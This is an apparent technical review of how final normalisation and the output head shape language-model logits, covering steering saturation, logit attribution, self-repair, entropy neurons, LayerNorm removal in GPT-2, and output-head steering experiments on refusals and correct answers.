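The effect saturates because the push makes the state longer and the normalisation divides by the new length. Once the push makes up nearly all of the state, the normalised state is close to (1.41, 0) and a stronger push cannot move it further, so A's probability can't exceed 0.804 this way. A push in the direction (1, −1) could raise it to 0.88, the maximum for any state in this model, because that direction also makes B's logit negative.

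Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a general version of this for pre-norm models, including when the steering happens at an earlier layer. The residual connections carry the added vector α*v* to the end. Later blocks react to it, but they read only normalised copies of the state, so what they add stays bounded however large α becomes. Eventually α*v* swamps everything else, and

$$y(\alpha) \to W\,\mathrm{LN}(v) \ \text{ as } \alpha \to +\infty, \qquad y(\alpha) \to W\,\mathrm{LN}(-v) \ \text{ as } \alpha \to -\infty$$

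These formulas do not depend on the prompt, so at extreme steering strengths the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the user wrote. This explains why the prediction error levelled off in their experiments. In their simplified model without normalisation, all the probability instead concentrates on the tokens that the steering vector favours most.

The limiting distribution can still be related to the concept. At a strength of 200, the ten most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "ecstatic" for joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. Steering at middle to late layers gave tokens closer to the concept than steering at early layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output stops depending on the prompt or collapses onto a few tokens, then searching only below that strength. Any pre-norm model has this kind of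 limit, but the strength at which a model approaches it depends on the lengths of its states and of the steering vector.

### The ellipsoid of possible logits

Saturation also has a geometric description. Before applying the gain, RMSNorm returns a vector of length √*d*, so all normalised states lie on a sphere. The gain and the unembedding matrix then stretch and rotate this sphere into an ellipsoid (LayerNorm's bias also shifts it). In the two-token model the sphere is a circle, and the logits always satisfy

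$$y_A^2 + y_B^2 = 2$$

If A's row in the unembedding matrix were (2, 0) instead of (1, 0), the logits would lie on the ellipse $y_A^2/4 + y_B^2 = 2$. An edit before the normalisation can only move the logits along this ellipse.

In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) use the ellipsoid to identify which model produced an output. They took next-token probabilities from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-oss. Because the vocabularies differ, they first mapped each model's outputs into the space of outputs each other model can produce, matching the probabilities of shared tokens as closely as possible. They then reversed the target model's final linear step and measured how far the result lay from the sphere. This distance was always smallest for the model that had produced the output, by several orders of magnitude. The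 test even distinguished the finished Olmo 2 from its second-to-last training checkpoint.

Nearly every model has an ellipsoid, but its shape differs from model to model. With LayerNorm, the ellipsoid also has one fewer dimension. The small constant ε puts the points slightly inside the surface, though Finlayson and colleagues found that this hardly matters for a model the size of Llama 3. Working out the shape from outputs alone would be very hard, since a model with states of 4,096 coordinates would require about 8.4 million outputs. In practice, finding out how far steering can move a particular model's logits requires its weights.

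### Splitting a logit into contributions

Because the final state is the sum of the token embedding and every sublayer's output, a linear output head would split each token's logit into one contribution from each of these components. The division by *r* stands in the way, because *r* depends on all the components together. *Direct logit attribution* gets round this by running the model once, recording *r*, and treating it as a constant. If $c_i$ is the output of component *i* and $w_t$ is the unembedding row of token *t*, a model with a final RMSNorm gives

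$$y_t = \frac{w_t\cdot(g\odot h)}{r} = \sum_i \frac{w_t\cdot(g\odot c_i)}{r}$$

These contributions always add up to the true logit, but removing a component would not necessarily lower the logit by the amount of its contribution, because *r* would change too.

Suppose that one component of the state (3, 4) contributed (0.5, 1) and the others contributed (2.5, 3). B's logit is 0.283 higher than A's. Attribution assigns half of this lead, 0.5/3.54 = 0.141, to the component. But if we remove the component, the root mean square of the state falls from 3.54 to 2.76, and B's remaining lead is 0.5/2.76 = 0.181. The lead falls by 0.102 instead of 0.141 because the smaller divisor offsets 28 per cent of the loss.

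Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect in real models. *Self-repair* is their term for what happens when researchers disable part of a model and the output changes less than that part's contribution would suggest. They had expected later sublayers to do nearly all of the compensating. For a component with no later sublayers to react to its removal, they derive

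$$\Delta y = \left(\frac{r}{r'} - 1\right) y + \frac{r}{r'}\,\Delta D$$

where *r* and *r*′ are the root mean squares before and after the removal, *y* is the original logit and Δ*D* is the change in the component's contribution, calculated with the old *r*. When the state gets shorter, *r*/*r*′ is greater than 1 and every existing logit grows.

The change in the divisor does not always repair the effect of a removal. In the earlier logit lens example, the later blocks contributed (−1, 2) to the state (3, 4). Without them the state is (4, 2), which favours A. Attribution predicts that B's lead will fall by 0.85, but it falls by 0.92 because the smaller divisor enlarges A's lead. The formula also covers steering, where a contribution is added instead of removed. A steering vector that makes the state longer adds its own contribution but also shrinks all the existing logits.

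Rushing and Nanda disabled individual attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention sublayer. The cleanest case is the last block of Pythia 160M, where the attention and feed-forward sublayers run side by side, so only the output head comes after them. For one attention head in that block, they selected the 2 per cent of a million tokens to which it contributed most. Replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text shortened the state for 91 per cent of these tokens. Replacing it with the head's average output did so for 99 per cent, and setting it to zero did so for all of them. This is likely because the output of a head that contributes strongly tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the state.

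The changes in scale were often small, but they can still matter. If *r*/*r*′ is only 1.02, two tokens that were 10 logits apart move 0.2 further apart, and a head's whole contribution is often only about 1. Across models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, the change in scale offset on average around 30 per cent of a head's contribution in many layers. This figure is very rough, because some individual percentages were so extreme that Rushing and Nanda capped them all between 0 and 100. They advise reading the average as a sign that the effect exists.

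They regard this kind of self-repair as a side effect of the arithmetic, not something training produced to protect the model. It still affects how researchers should interpret interventions. Setting one head in Pythia 160M to zero sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head had been supporting that token. Researchers can avoid such results by holding the normalisation scale fixed or by replacing a component's output with something more realistic than zero.

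### Neurons that act through the scale

Some neurons appear to use the normalisation scale to adjust how confident the model is. Earlier researchers had noticed that some neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small have large output weights but almost no effect on any particular token's logit. Weight decay penalises large weights, so these neurons were probably doing something useful. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that they work by increasing the norm of the state.

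We can see how by giving the two-token model a third coordinate that the unembedding matrix ignores. The state (3, 4, 0) has a root mean square of 2.89, and B gets a probability of 0.59. If a neuron adds (0, 0, 12), the root mean square rises to 7.51, both logits shrink, and B's probability falls to 0.53. Direct logit attribution would assign the neuron zero contribution to both tokens. The first-order formula would also miss the effect, because the added vector is perpendicular to the state.

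GPT-2 Small has an approximate version of this ignored coordinate. Its states have 768 coordinates, and the unembedding matrix shrinks them almost to nothing in about a dozen directions. Stolfo and colleagues found that the neurons they call *entropy neurons* write almost entirely into those directions. The name comes from entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability.

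They tested the mechanism by fixing each neuron at its average value and measuring the change in the model's prediction error, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the change in error, and in some cases nearly all of it.

The results were broadly the same in GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Microsoft's Phi-2, Google's Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. This is good evidence of functional sharing because it concerns what the normalisation does in trained models, some with LayerNorm and some with RMSNorm, and not just their shared formula. The list includes no Qwen model. Entropy neurons also seem to survive post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that the entropy neurons of base models and their post-trained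 versions largely overlap, and concludes that these neurons cannot explain why the two differ in confidence.

Stolfo and colleagues also studied repetitive text, where a model can predict the next token by copying. There the entropy neurons made the model less confident, which makes its predictions slightly worse while the repetition continues but limits how bad they are when the repetition ends.

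### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

The division complicates attribution and steering, so an obvious experiment is to remove it. Heimersheim tried this on GPT-2 Small by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average. Replacing it everywhere at once broke the model beyond recovery, but replacing it one layer at a time, with some further training in between, worked. The process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU, and the prediction error rose by about 0.05 compared with the best model that had the same training but kept LayerNorm.

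Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They removed the normalisation before the feed-forward sublayers first, then the one before attention, and then the final one. To keep the larger models stable, they added a training penalty for differences between token positions in the standard deviation of the final states. As a control, they gave each model the same amount of extra training without removing any normalisation. The table shows each model's average prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) on the Pile, a large text collection, excluding sequences with tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning data.

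| GPT-2 size | Original | Extra training, LayerNorm kept | Extra training, LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.79 | 2.81 | 2.88 |
| Medium | 2.54 | 2.57 | 2.64 |
| Large | 2.43 | 2.51 | 2.52 |
| XL | 2.37 | 2.38 | 2.40 |

Removing LayerNorm raised cross-entropy loss, compared with the control, by about 0.06 in the two smaller models and 0.01 to 0.02 in the two larger ones. An increase of 0.02 means the model gave the correct token about 2 per cent less probability, on a geometric average. Training for longer did not eliminate the difference.

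These averages don't reflect a serious failure on the unfiltered Pile, where the XL model without LayerNorm had a mean error of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. The medians were close (1.09 and 1.01). Baroni and colleagues attribute the high mean to a very small number of sequences on which the model was wildly overconfident. That is plausible because, without the division, the logits are no longer confined to an ellipsoid, so a state with an unusually large norm can produce enormous logits.

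Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small made direct logit attribution exact, as it must be when the divisor is constant. In the original model, the contributions attributed to attention heads differed from the measured effects of removing those heads by 49 per cent of the average effect. Treating the scale as fixed can therefore produce errors this large in an ordinary model.

In a test on 480 prompts, removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not improve a related shortcut called *attribution patching*. This method uses a gradient to estimate what would happen if researchers replaced a state with the corresponding state from another run. It is known to be inaccurate for the residual stream, and researchers had suspected that LayerNorm was the cause, because the gradient misses any change along the state's own direction. The rest of the network is also non-linear, and that seems to matter more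 for changes made several blocks before the end.

Removing LayerNorm also confirmed how entropy neurons work. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three in each version of GPT-2 Medium. Fixing them at their average values raised the original model's prediction error but had no effect on the model without LayerNorm. That model was also more confident overall, as the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The disabled neurons may not account for the whole drop, because the remaining sublayers also had to work with unnormalised inputs. GPT-2 can therefore predict text almost as well without the division, but its confidence is less reliable. Neither study tried the removal on Llama or Qwen.

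### Exact linear maps for a single input

It is also possible to freeze the scale without retraining, as long as the input stays the same. At the state (3, 4), RMSNorm gives the same result as multiplying by the constant 1/3.54. Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applies this idea to the entire network. For one input, he freezes the scale of every normalisation, the attention weights and the non-linear part of each feed-forward layer. What remains is a single matrix $J_i$ for each input token, and the model's final normalised state is exactly

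$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sum_i J_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token *i*. In Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, the reconstruction matched the model's own result with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, which is about as close as the computer's arithmetic allows.

Multiplying the ordinary derivative of RMSNorm by the state does not reconstruct the output, because the derivative is zero in the direction of the state. In the two-token model, where the state is (3, 4), the product is (0, 0). The frozen derivative, which treats the normalisation scale as constant, gives the correct output, (0.85, 1.13).

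The method works across these families because their sublayers use the same kinds of operation, with no added constants. (GPT-2 has biases, so its version would need a constant term.) This is another case of structural sharing, but the near-perfect accuracy does not extend to interventions. The matrices are exact only for the input that produced them, and Golden notes that they fail even for nearby inputs. The last column of the saturation table shows the same problem on a small scale. With the divisor frozen at 3.54, adding (30, 0) appears to make A certain, while the real model gives A a probability of 0.77.

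## What does steering at the output head do to the text?

A vector added after the last block passes through only the output head. This makes its effect much easier to work out than that of a vector added at a middle layer, but also limits what the vector can do.

### A fixed vector as a logit bias

Suppose a researcher adds a fixed vector *v* after the final normalisation. If *n* is the normalised state, the new logits are

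$$y' = W(n + v) = Wn + Wv = y + Wv$$

The term *Wv* contains one number for each token and does not depend on *n*. Steering here is therefore the same as a *logit bias*, which adds a fixed amount to each token's score regardless of the text.

A vector added before the normalisation also changes the root mean square of the state, from *r* to *r*′. With a final RMSNorm, the new logits are

$$y' = \frac{r}{r'}\,y + \frac{1}{r'}\,W(g \odot v)$$

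Both parts of the effect therefore vary with context. The table shows the probability of token A in the two-token model when (3, 0) is inserted at each place.

| Final state | No steering | Added after the normalisation | Added before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| (30, 40) | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| (1, 7) | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.37 |

Adding the vector after the normalisation always raises A's logit by 3, which multiplies the odds of A against B by about 20. Adding it before the normalisation has a moderate effect on (3, 4) and almost none on (30, 40).

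Adding *v* to the bias of GPT-2's final LayerNorm would steer the model permanently without extra code. In Llama and Qwen, a new bias in the unembedding step would have the same effect.

A steering vector can't produce every possible logit bias. In Qwen3 1.7B, the vector has 2,048 entries, while the vocabulary has 151,669 tokens. Raising one token's score also raises the scores of tokens with similar rows in the unembedding matrix.

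### LM-Steer

An early method for steering at the output head made the change depend on the context. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, left the state alone and changed the rows of the unembedding matrix. Their method, LM-Steer, replaces each token's row $w_t$ with

$$w_t' = (I + \varepsilon M)\,w_t$$

where *M* is a learned square matrix and ε sets the strength. The new logit is a dot product with the normalised state, and the matrix can move from one side of the product to the other:

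$$y_t' = n \cdot (I+\varepsilon M)\,w_t = \big(n + \varepsilon M^{\top} n\big)\cdot w_t$$

Changing every row this way is therefore equivalent to adding $\varepsilon M^{\top} n$ to the normalised state. Unlike a fixed vector, this addition depends on $n$.

In the two-token model, suppose LM-Steer changes A's row from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) and leaves B's row at (0, 1). This adds half of the state's second coordinate to A's logit. For the state (3, 4), A's probability rises from 0.43 to 0.57. The probabilities don't change for the state (4, 0), because its second coordinate is zero.

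Han and colleagues trained *M* to make text with the desired style more likely under a positive ε and text with the opposite style more likely under a negative one. For the 762-million-parameter GPT-2, *M* is 0.2 per cent of the model's size. They compared LM-Steer with a "soft blacklist", which learns a fixed offset for every token's logit. They note that adding a learned vector to the state has a similar effect, so this baseline directly tests how much a logit bias can achieve.

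One task was to make continuations less toxic. The models continued each of 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times, adding up to 20 tokens each time, and an automatic service scored the toxicity from 0 to 1. The other task was to make continuations of news and web text positive or negative. The table gives the results for GPT-2. The steered models have 762 million parameters, but the unsteered toxicity figures come from the smallest GPT-2, so comparing the last two columns is fairer.

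| Measure | Unsteered | Soft blacklist | LM-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest toxicity among 25 continuations, average | 0.527 | 0.270 | 0.249 |
| Probability of toxicity above 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.154 | 0.089 |
| Positive continuations of neutral prompts, per cent | 50.0 | 86.4 | 90.7 |
| Positive continuations of negative prompts, per cent | 0.0 | 25.6 | 41.2 |

The fixed offset achieved most of the effect on toxicity and on neutral prompts. It fell well behind when the prompt favoured the opposite of the target, which is where adapting to the context should help most. DExperts, an older method that adjusts the logits using separately trained models, was better than LM-Steer at producing negative text from positive prompts. With DExperts, 36 per cent of continuations stayed positive, compared with 55 per cent for LM-Steer.

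Human readers found a smaller difference than the automatic scores suggest. Four students compared LM-Steer's continuations with GPT-2's. They rated LM-Steer's less toxic in 24.5 per cent of comparisons and GPT-2's less toxic in 19 per cent, and rated the rest as ties.

Han and colleagues also reduced toxicity in Pythia, GPT-J and Llama 2 models with LM-Steer, which beat the other methods at every size they tried. This is early evidence of functional sharing at the output head, since Pythia and GPT-J use a final LayerNorm while Llama 2 uses a final RMSNorm. But the evidence covers only toxicity in very short continuations, and the models are now old.

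### How a change reaches later tokens

A change after the last block can affect later positions only by changing which token is chosen. Positions otherwise exchange information in the attention sublayers, which are inside the blocks. Each position computes a *key* and a *value* from its current state. A later position compares its *query* with the earlier keys to give each earlier position a weight, then adds up the values using those weights. The model stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

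The model computes keys and values inside its blocks, so an edit at the output head cannot change them for that position. The edit changes the logits, which influence the token the model picks, and that token becomes the input for the next step. If the model would have picked the same token anyway, the edit has no effect on the rest of the text.

Editing the final state at any prompt position except the last has no effect on the text, because the model doesn't use the predictions at those positions. Editing it at a single generation step has the same effect as typing the resulting token by hand and letting the model continue.

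If a vector is instead added at a middle layer, such as after block 14 of a 28-block model, the remaining 14 blocks compute their keys and values from altered states. Later positions attend to these keys and values, so the steering can change later text even when the next token stays the same. The vector's effect can also vary with context because the later blocks process it, whereas a fixed vector added at the output head after the normalisation shifts the logits by the same amount in every context.

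### Pushing a model to refuse

An experiment on refusals shows how much the choice of one token can affect the text. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, many of them about events after its training data ended. The model answered 30 per cent correctly, refused 19 per cent and answered the rest wrongly. He trained a linear classifier to predict from the final state, before the first token of the answer, whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly. He then took a steering direction from the classifier's weights.

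When this direction was passed through the output head, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". Most of the model's refusals begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so the direction seems to represent the word that opens these refusals more than a general awareness of not knowing.

Kazei then added the direction once, to the state of the last prompt token, between the last block and the final normalisation. He tested 30 questions of each kind and measured the size of the added vector as a multiple of the state's average length. He also used Qwen3-1.7B to classify each full answer as a refusal, correct or wrong. The results in the table are percentages.

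| Push | Wrong answers that now open like a refusal | Wrong answers that become refusals | Refusals that remain refusals | Correct answers that remain correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0 | 10 | 17 | 93 |
| −0.3 | 3 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| none | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 13 | 100 | 87 |
| 0.9 | 97 | 30 | 100 | 57 |
| 1.8 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 53 |

A push of 0.9 made nearly all the wrong answers open like refusals, but only 30 per cent of them ended as refusals. In the others, the model wrote something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Doubling the push did not help, because the opening word was already almost certain. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers, so blocking the refusal did not reveal correct answers that the model had been withholding.

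Three random directions of the same length, and a direction from a classifier trained on shuffled labels, had no comparable effect when the push was shorter than the hidden state. With a larger push, one random direction also stopped some refusals, so the results of very strong pushes may be partly due to their size rather than their direction.

As another control, Kazei left the state unchanged and wrote the opening word into the answer. About a third of the answers again became refusals. He takes this as a sign that the push works entirely through the first token. A push at this point in the network could hardly work any other way, because the last block has already computed its keys and values. The two methods could differ only if they produced different opening words.

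This also explains why three quite different directions turned about the same share of answers into refusals. One came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a state into a small number of recurring features. Another came from maximising the probability of an opening word through the output head. The angles between these two and the third, the classifier's direction, ranged from 50 to 81 degrees. The autoencoder's direction flipped the opening of all 30 wrong answers with a push of 0.46, about half of what the classifier's direction needed.

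Only Qwen3-1.7B provides good evidence about the output head. In Llama 3.2 3B, Kazei pushed at layer 28, the deepest one, but the model refused so often that he had only 12 wrong answers to test. In the clearest result, a push away from refusal changed 3 of 15 refusals into wrong answers. In Gemma 2 2B he pushed at layer 19, a middle layer, so later blocks could still process the change. Pushes of 0.31 and 0.92 turned 30 and 40 per cent of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 20 per cent for random directions. Much stronger pushes reached 87 per cent.

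### Supplying the start of the right answer

The right first token narrows down what can follow, so correct answers might be a better target than refusals. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested this on eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 questions about people, places and works from PopQA, a question set built from a database of facts. They counted a question as a failure if some other word-like token scored higher than the first token of the correct answer.

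For each failure, they measured how far the normalised state points along the correct token's row, $w_a$. Call this number π. They then set it to a target *T*, usually the median among questions the same model had answered correctly:

$$n \leftarrow n + (T - \pi)\,\frac{w_a}{\|w_a\|}$$

The direction and size of this vector both depend on the question. The researcher must already know the answer, so the method is no use for correcting mistakes.

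The edit put the correct token first in 83 to 92 per cent of failures. Random directions of the same length did so in at most 0.6 per cent. Lowering the score of the leading wrong token worked in only 3 to 8 per cent, because another wrong token usually took its place or the correct one was still too far behind.

Stronger edits worked much more often. With a target at the 25th percentile of the model's successes, the edit worked in 32 to 82 per cent of failures, depending on the model. At the 75th percentile, it worked in at least 94 per cent in every model. The arithmetic guarantees some success, because a large enough push along a token's row will usually put that token first. It is more informative that a level typical of the model's own correct answers is usually enough.

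When the edit failed, the original rival was nearly always still ahead. The rival may have started with a high logit, and the edit also raises that logit if the two tokens' rows point in similar directions. Suppose the correct token's row is (1, 0) and its rival's is (0.8, 0.6). Adding (1, 0) to the state raises the correct token's logit by 1 and the rival's by 0.8, so the gap closes by only 0.2. Ruscio and Thompson could calculate in advance whether the original rival would stay ahead, and every edit they predicted would fail for this reason did fail.

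They then let the models write full answers, making the edit only at the first step. The correct first token appeared in 83 to 93 per cent of failures, but the full answer was right in only 31 to 38 per cent. For example, if the answer were "New Zealand", the edit might produce "New" and the model continue with "York". Pushing the rival down as well increased the number of correct first tokens but did not consistently increase the number of correct answers.

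In a repeat of the experiment on five Qwen3 base models, the edit put the correct token first in 47 per cent of failures at 0.6 billion parameters and 85 per cent at 14 billion, though the increase with size was not steady. Full answers were right in 21 to 37 per cent. In all these runs the first token had to contain a letter or digit. That restriction alone gave the right answer in only 1.5 to 5 per cent, so it does not explain the result.

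An edit that didn't use the correct answer did much worse. Ruscio and Thompson estimated a direction in the unembedding matrix that favours common words and removed it from the final state. This put the correct token first in 2 to 5 per cent of failures in the eight main models, slightly more often than removing random directions did. In Qwen3 it did no better than removing random directions.

Failures were no easier to fix when the correct answer was readable at a middle layer. In the eight main models, among failures with a similar gap between the two tokens, those where the logit lens had ranked the correct token above other plausible answers recovered 7 to 16 percentage points less often. The difference could be chance in three of the models.

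The most useful comparison with earlier layers used questions that a model answered correctly under one phrasing but not another. Ruscio and Thompson copied the state at the last prompt position from the successful run into the failed one, three-quarters of the way through the network, and ran the remaining blocks. The correct token then ranked first in 56 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 12 per cent when the copied state came from a different question. The state therefore already contains the information that favours the right answer before the last quarter of the blocks. These comparisons used only 18 to 45 pairs per model.

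### One vector trained at one layer

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of the output head with earlier layers. They trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each run they added one vector after one layer, at every token position, and froze the rest of the model. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a program checked the answers. Training then adjusted the vector to make solutions more likely if they scored above the average for that problem.

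The table shows the average percentage score on six sets of mathematics problems, including competition problems. With *sampling*, the model draws each token at random according to its probability. With *greedy* decoding, it always takes the most likely token. Layer numbers start from zero.

| Where the vector goes | Qwen, sampling | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampling | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
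| No vector | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Layer 16 (Qwen) or 9 (Llama) | 40.1 | 41.8 | 24.7 | 25.5 |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Training all the weights | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

With sampling, the last-layer vector gave Qwen about half the improvement of training all the weights, but it gave Llama only a fifth. A vector at a middle layer gave nearly 90 per cent in both models. With greedy decoding, the last-layer vector still helped Qwen but did almost nothing for Llama, so in Llama it may have done little more than offset some of the errors that random sampling causes.

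Sinii and colleagues found a simple explanation for the gain in Qwen. When they multiplied the last-layer vector by the unembedding matrix, the top token was "To". They then compared the model's probabilities with and without the vector on 1,000 problems. The largest increases were again for "To", mostly at the very start of the solution. When they removed the vector and instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from the vector.

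The vector is present at every position but matters mainly at the first, because it acts like a logit bias, which multiplies odds. If "To" has odds of one to four, multiplying them by 20 raises them to five to one. If its odds are one to a million, as they might be in the middle of an equation, they become one to 50,000 and the text stays the same. The comparison with a logit bias is only approximate because the vector is added before the final normalisation.

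In Llama the corresponding token was "Step", and the vector was much less closely aligned with any single token. Adding "Step" to the prompt also improved the model. With greedy decoding, the prompt change worked better than the vector, probably because the vector keeps acting after the first token and disturbs later steps. Training on a different set of problems again produced vectors that favoured "To" in Qwen and "Step" in Llama. Steering at the output head therefore has the same kind of effect in both models, but the benefit differs.

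### What one more block adds

Moving the vector back one layer raised Qwen's score from 29.4 to 36.9 and Llama's from 14.7 to 20.1. To find out why, Sinii and colleagues took the vector trained at Qwen's second-to-last layer and inserted it at different points in the last block. It performed about as well as the last-layer vector when it skipped the entire block, and it kept more than half of its gain when it skipped only the attention sublayer. This suggests that the feed-forward network produces most of the extra gain.

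The rest of the gain in Qwen came through the values of a single attention head. Changing the queries or keys of any one head had little effect. Because the attention weights add up to 1, shifting every position's value by the same vector shifts the head's output by a fixed amount, no matter which positions the head attends to. The attention sublayer therefore passes on this constant shift, and the non-linear feed-forward network turns it into different changes for different states.

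The changes in the text were more varied too. The vector still promoted "To" at the start, but later it also promoted words about working, such as "calculations" where the model would have written "solution". It also made line breaks and comments in code more likely. In Llama, the vector kept about 70 per cent of its gain when it skipped attention, and no single head accounted for the rest.

Vectors from earlier layers changed Qwen's final state, the one that reaches the output head, in similar directions, while the last-layer vector changed it in a quite different direction. Sinii and colleagues measured the average change that each vector caused. For any two vectors from before the last layer, the changes had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The last-layer vector's similarity to the others was about 0.21.

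Steering also worked less well at some middle layers. In Qwen, vectors at layers 23 and 24 scored about 21 per cent, compared with 35.5 at layer 22 and 38.2 at layer 25. Most of the difference disappeared when Sinii and colleagues trained a vector just after the normalisation at the start of layer 25. So a normalisation inside the network can also weaken a steering vector, and a method that always steers at the same relative depth could happen to use such a layer.

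### Reusing the vectors in related models

Sinii and colleagues also moved vectors between models with the same size and number of layers, such as a base model and its instruction-tuned version. These tests used a vector at every layer, so they don't isolate the output head's effect. The researchers scaled each recipient model's score so that 0 was its score without vectors and 1 was its score with its own vectors.

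Vectors from the base model scored 0.94 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.74 in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Transfer from the instruction-tuned models to the base models was weaker, at 0.38 and 0.28. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored −0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They lowered that model's result by only one point, but the score is strongly negative because the model's own vectors raised it by only three.

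The Llama result depended on the prompt format. In the test that gave 0.74, the instruction-tuned model used the base model's format and scored 3.3 per cent without vectors. The base model's vectors raised this to 17.0 per cent. With the format from the main experiments, the instruction-tuned model scored 11.8 per cent without vectors and 11.7 per cent with the base model's vectors.

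## Do readable layers respond to steering in every family?

Finding the best layer to steer usually takes a separate experiment at every layer, whereas the logit lens needs only one run per prompt. If steering worked wherever the lens could read a concept, researchers could use the lens to choose an intervention point in any model family. The evidence supports steering at readable layers for vectors that favour a particular word, but much less for vectors that specify a task.

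### Editing through the lens

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) ran the lens backwards as part of an early comparison of intervention methods. They multiplied a state by the unembedding matrix to get token scores, raised the score of one token, such as "coffee", above all the others, and converted the scores back into a state. For the conversion they used a pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. They did the same with the tuned lens, and compared both with sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and linear probes (classifiers trained to detect a concept in a state).

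The tests covered GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with ten simple topics and 210 open-ended prompts. An edit counted as successful if the topic word appeared in the next 30 tokens. For edits of the same size, the two lenses generally did best. They succeeded in about 50 to 60 per cent of cases while keeping the text nearly as coherent as the unedited model's. Asking the model to write about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence. The logit lens could not steer a model towards writing in French, because no single token stands for French.

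The probes detected every topic with 100 per cent accuracy, but changing the text with them took much larger edits. In GPT-2, lens edits at a fixed strength setting worked far better in later layers, but strong enough edits worked in almost every layer.

### A lens score for each layer

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested whether lens readings predict the effect of steering. The measure is the share of prompts for which the lens's top token at layer ℓ is the correct answer:

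$$A_{\mathrm{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_v \big(W\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v = t_i\Big]$$

Here $t_i$ is the correct token for prompt *i*, and the bracket is 1 when the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. Billa computed each steering vector as the usual difference of averages, between prompts with one particular answer, such as "Spanish", and other prompts of the same type. Adding this vector at one layer when the model runs on the other prompts should make it more likely to answer "Spanish", and the steering effect is the rise in that answer's probability.

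The first experiments used five types of prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, lens accuracy was zero in the first 16 layers and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The steering effect followed a similar pattern. Within each prompt type, its rank correlation with lens accuracy across the 26 layers was between 0.72 and 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of layers. Some of this correlation arises because both increase with depth. After controlling for depth, the pooled correlation was 0.51, and the correlation for geography was no longer significant.

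The table shows the layer where lens accuracy peaked in four models, counting from zero, with the accuracy in per cent.

| Prompts | Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Mistral 7B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 23 (68.6) | 29 (99.5) | 30 (69.5) | 26 (93.5) |
| Geography | 25 (28.4) | 25 (68.0) | 25 (54.0) | 25 (59.0) |
| Days, months and letters | 24 (71.1) | 31 (82.0) | 31 (73.5) | 26 (78.0) |
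| Opposites, plurals and tenses | 24 (51.2) | 31 (71.5) | 31 (65.0) | 26 (50.0) |
| Analogies | 24 (45.1) | 29 (41.5) | 31 (76.5) | 26 (38.5) |

Every peak is in the last quarter of the network. Billa measured the correlation with steering for three types of prompt in each model, and all twelve correlations were positive, ranging from 0.66 to 0.93.

In Gemma, steering at the layer with the highest lens accuracy, excluding the last layer, gave at least 99.6 per cent of the best possible effect for every prompt type. Always steering at the second-to-last layer was nearly as good, giving 79 per cent of the best effect for geography, 92 per cent for arithmetic and almost all of it for the other types. The tuned lens was less useful for choosing a layer, and for analogies the layer chosen with it gave only 8 per cent of the best effect. Probes didn't help identify the best layer because they scored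 above 93 per cent at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

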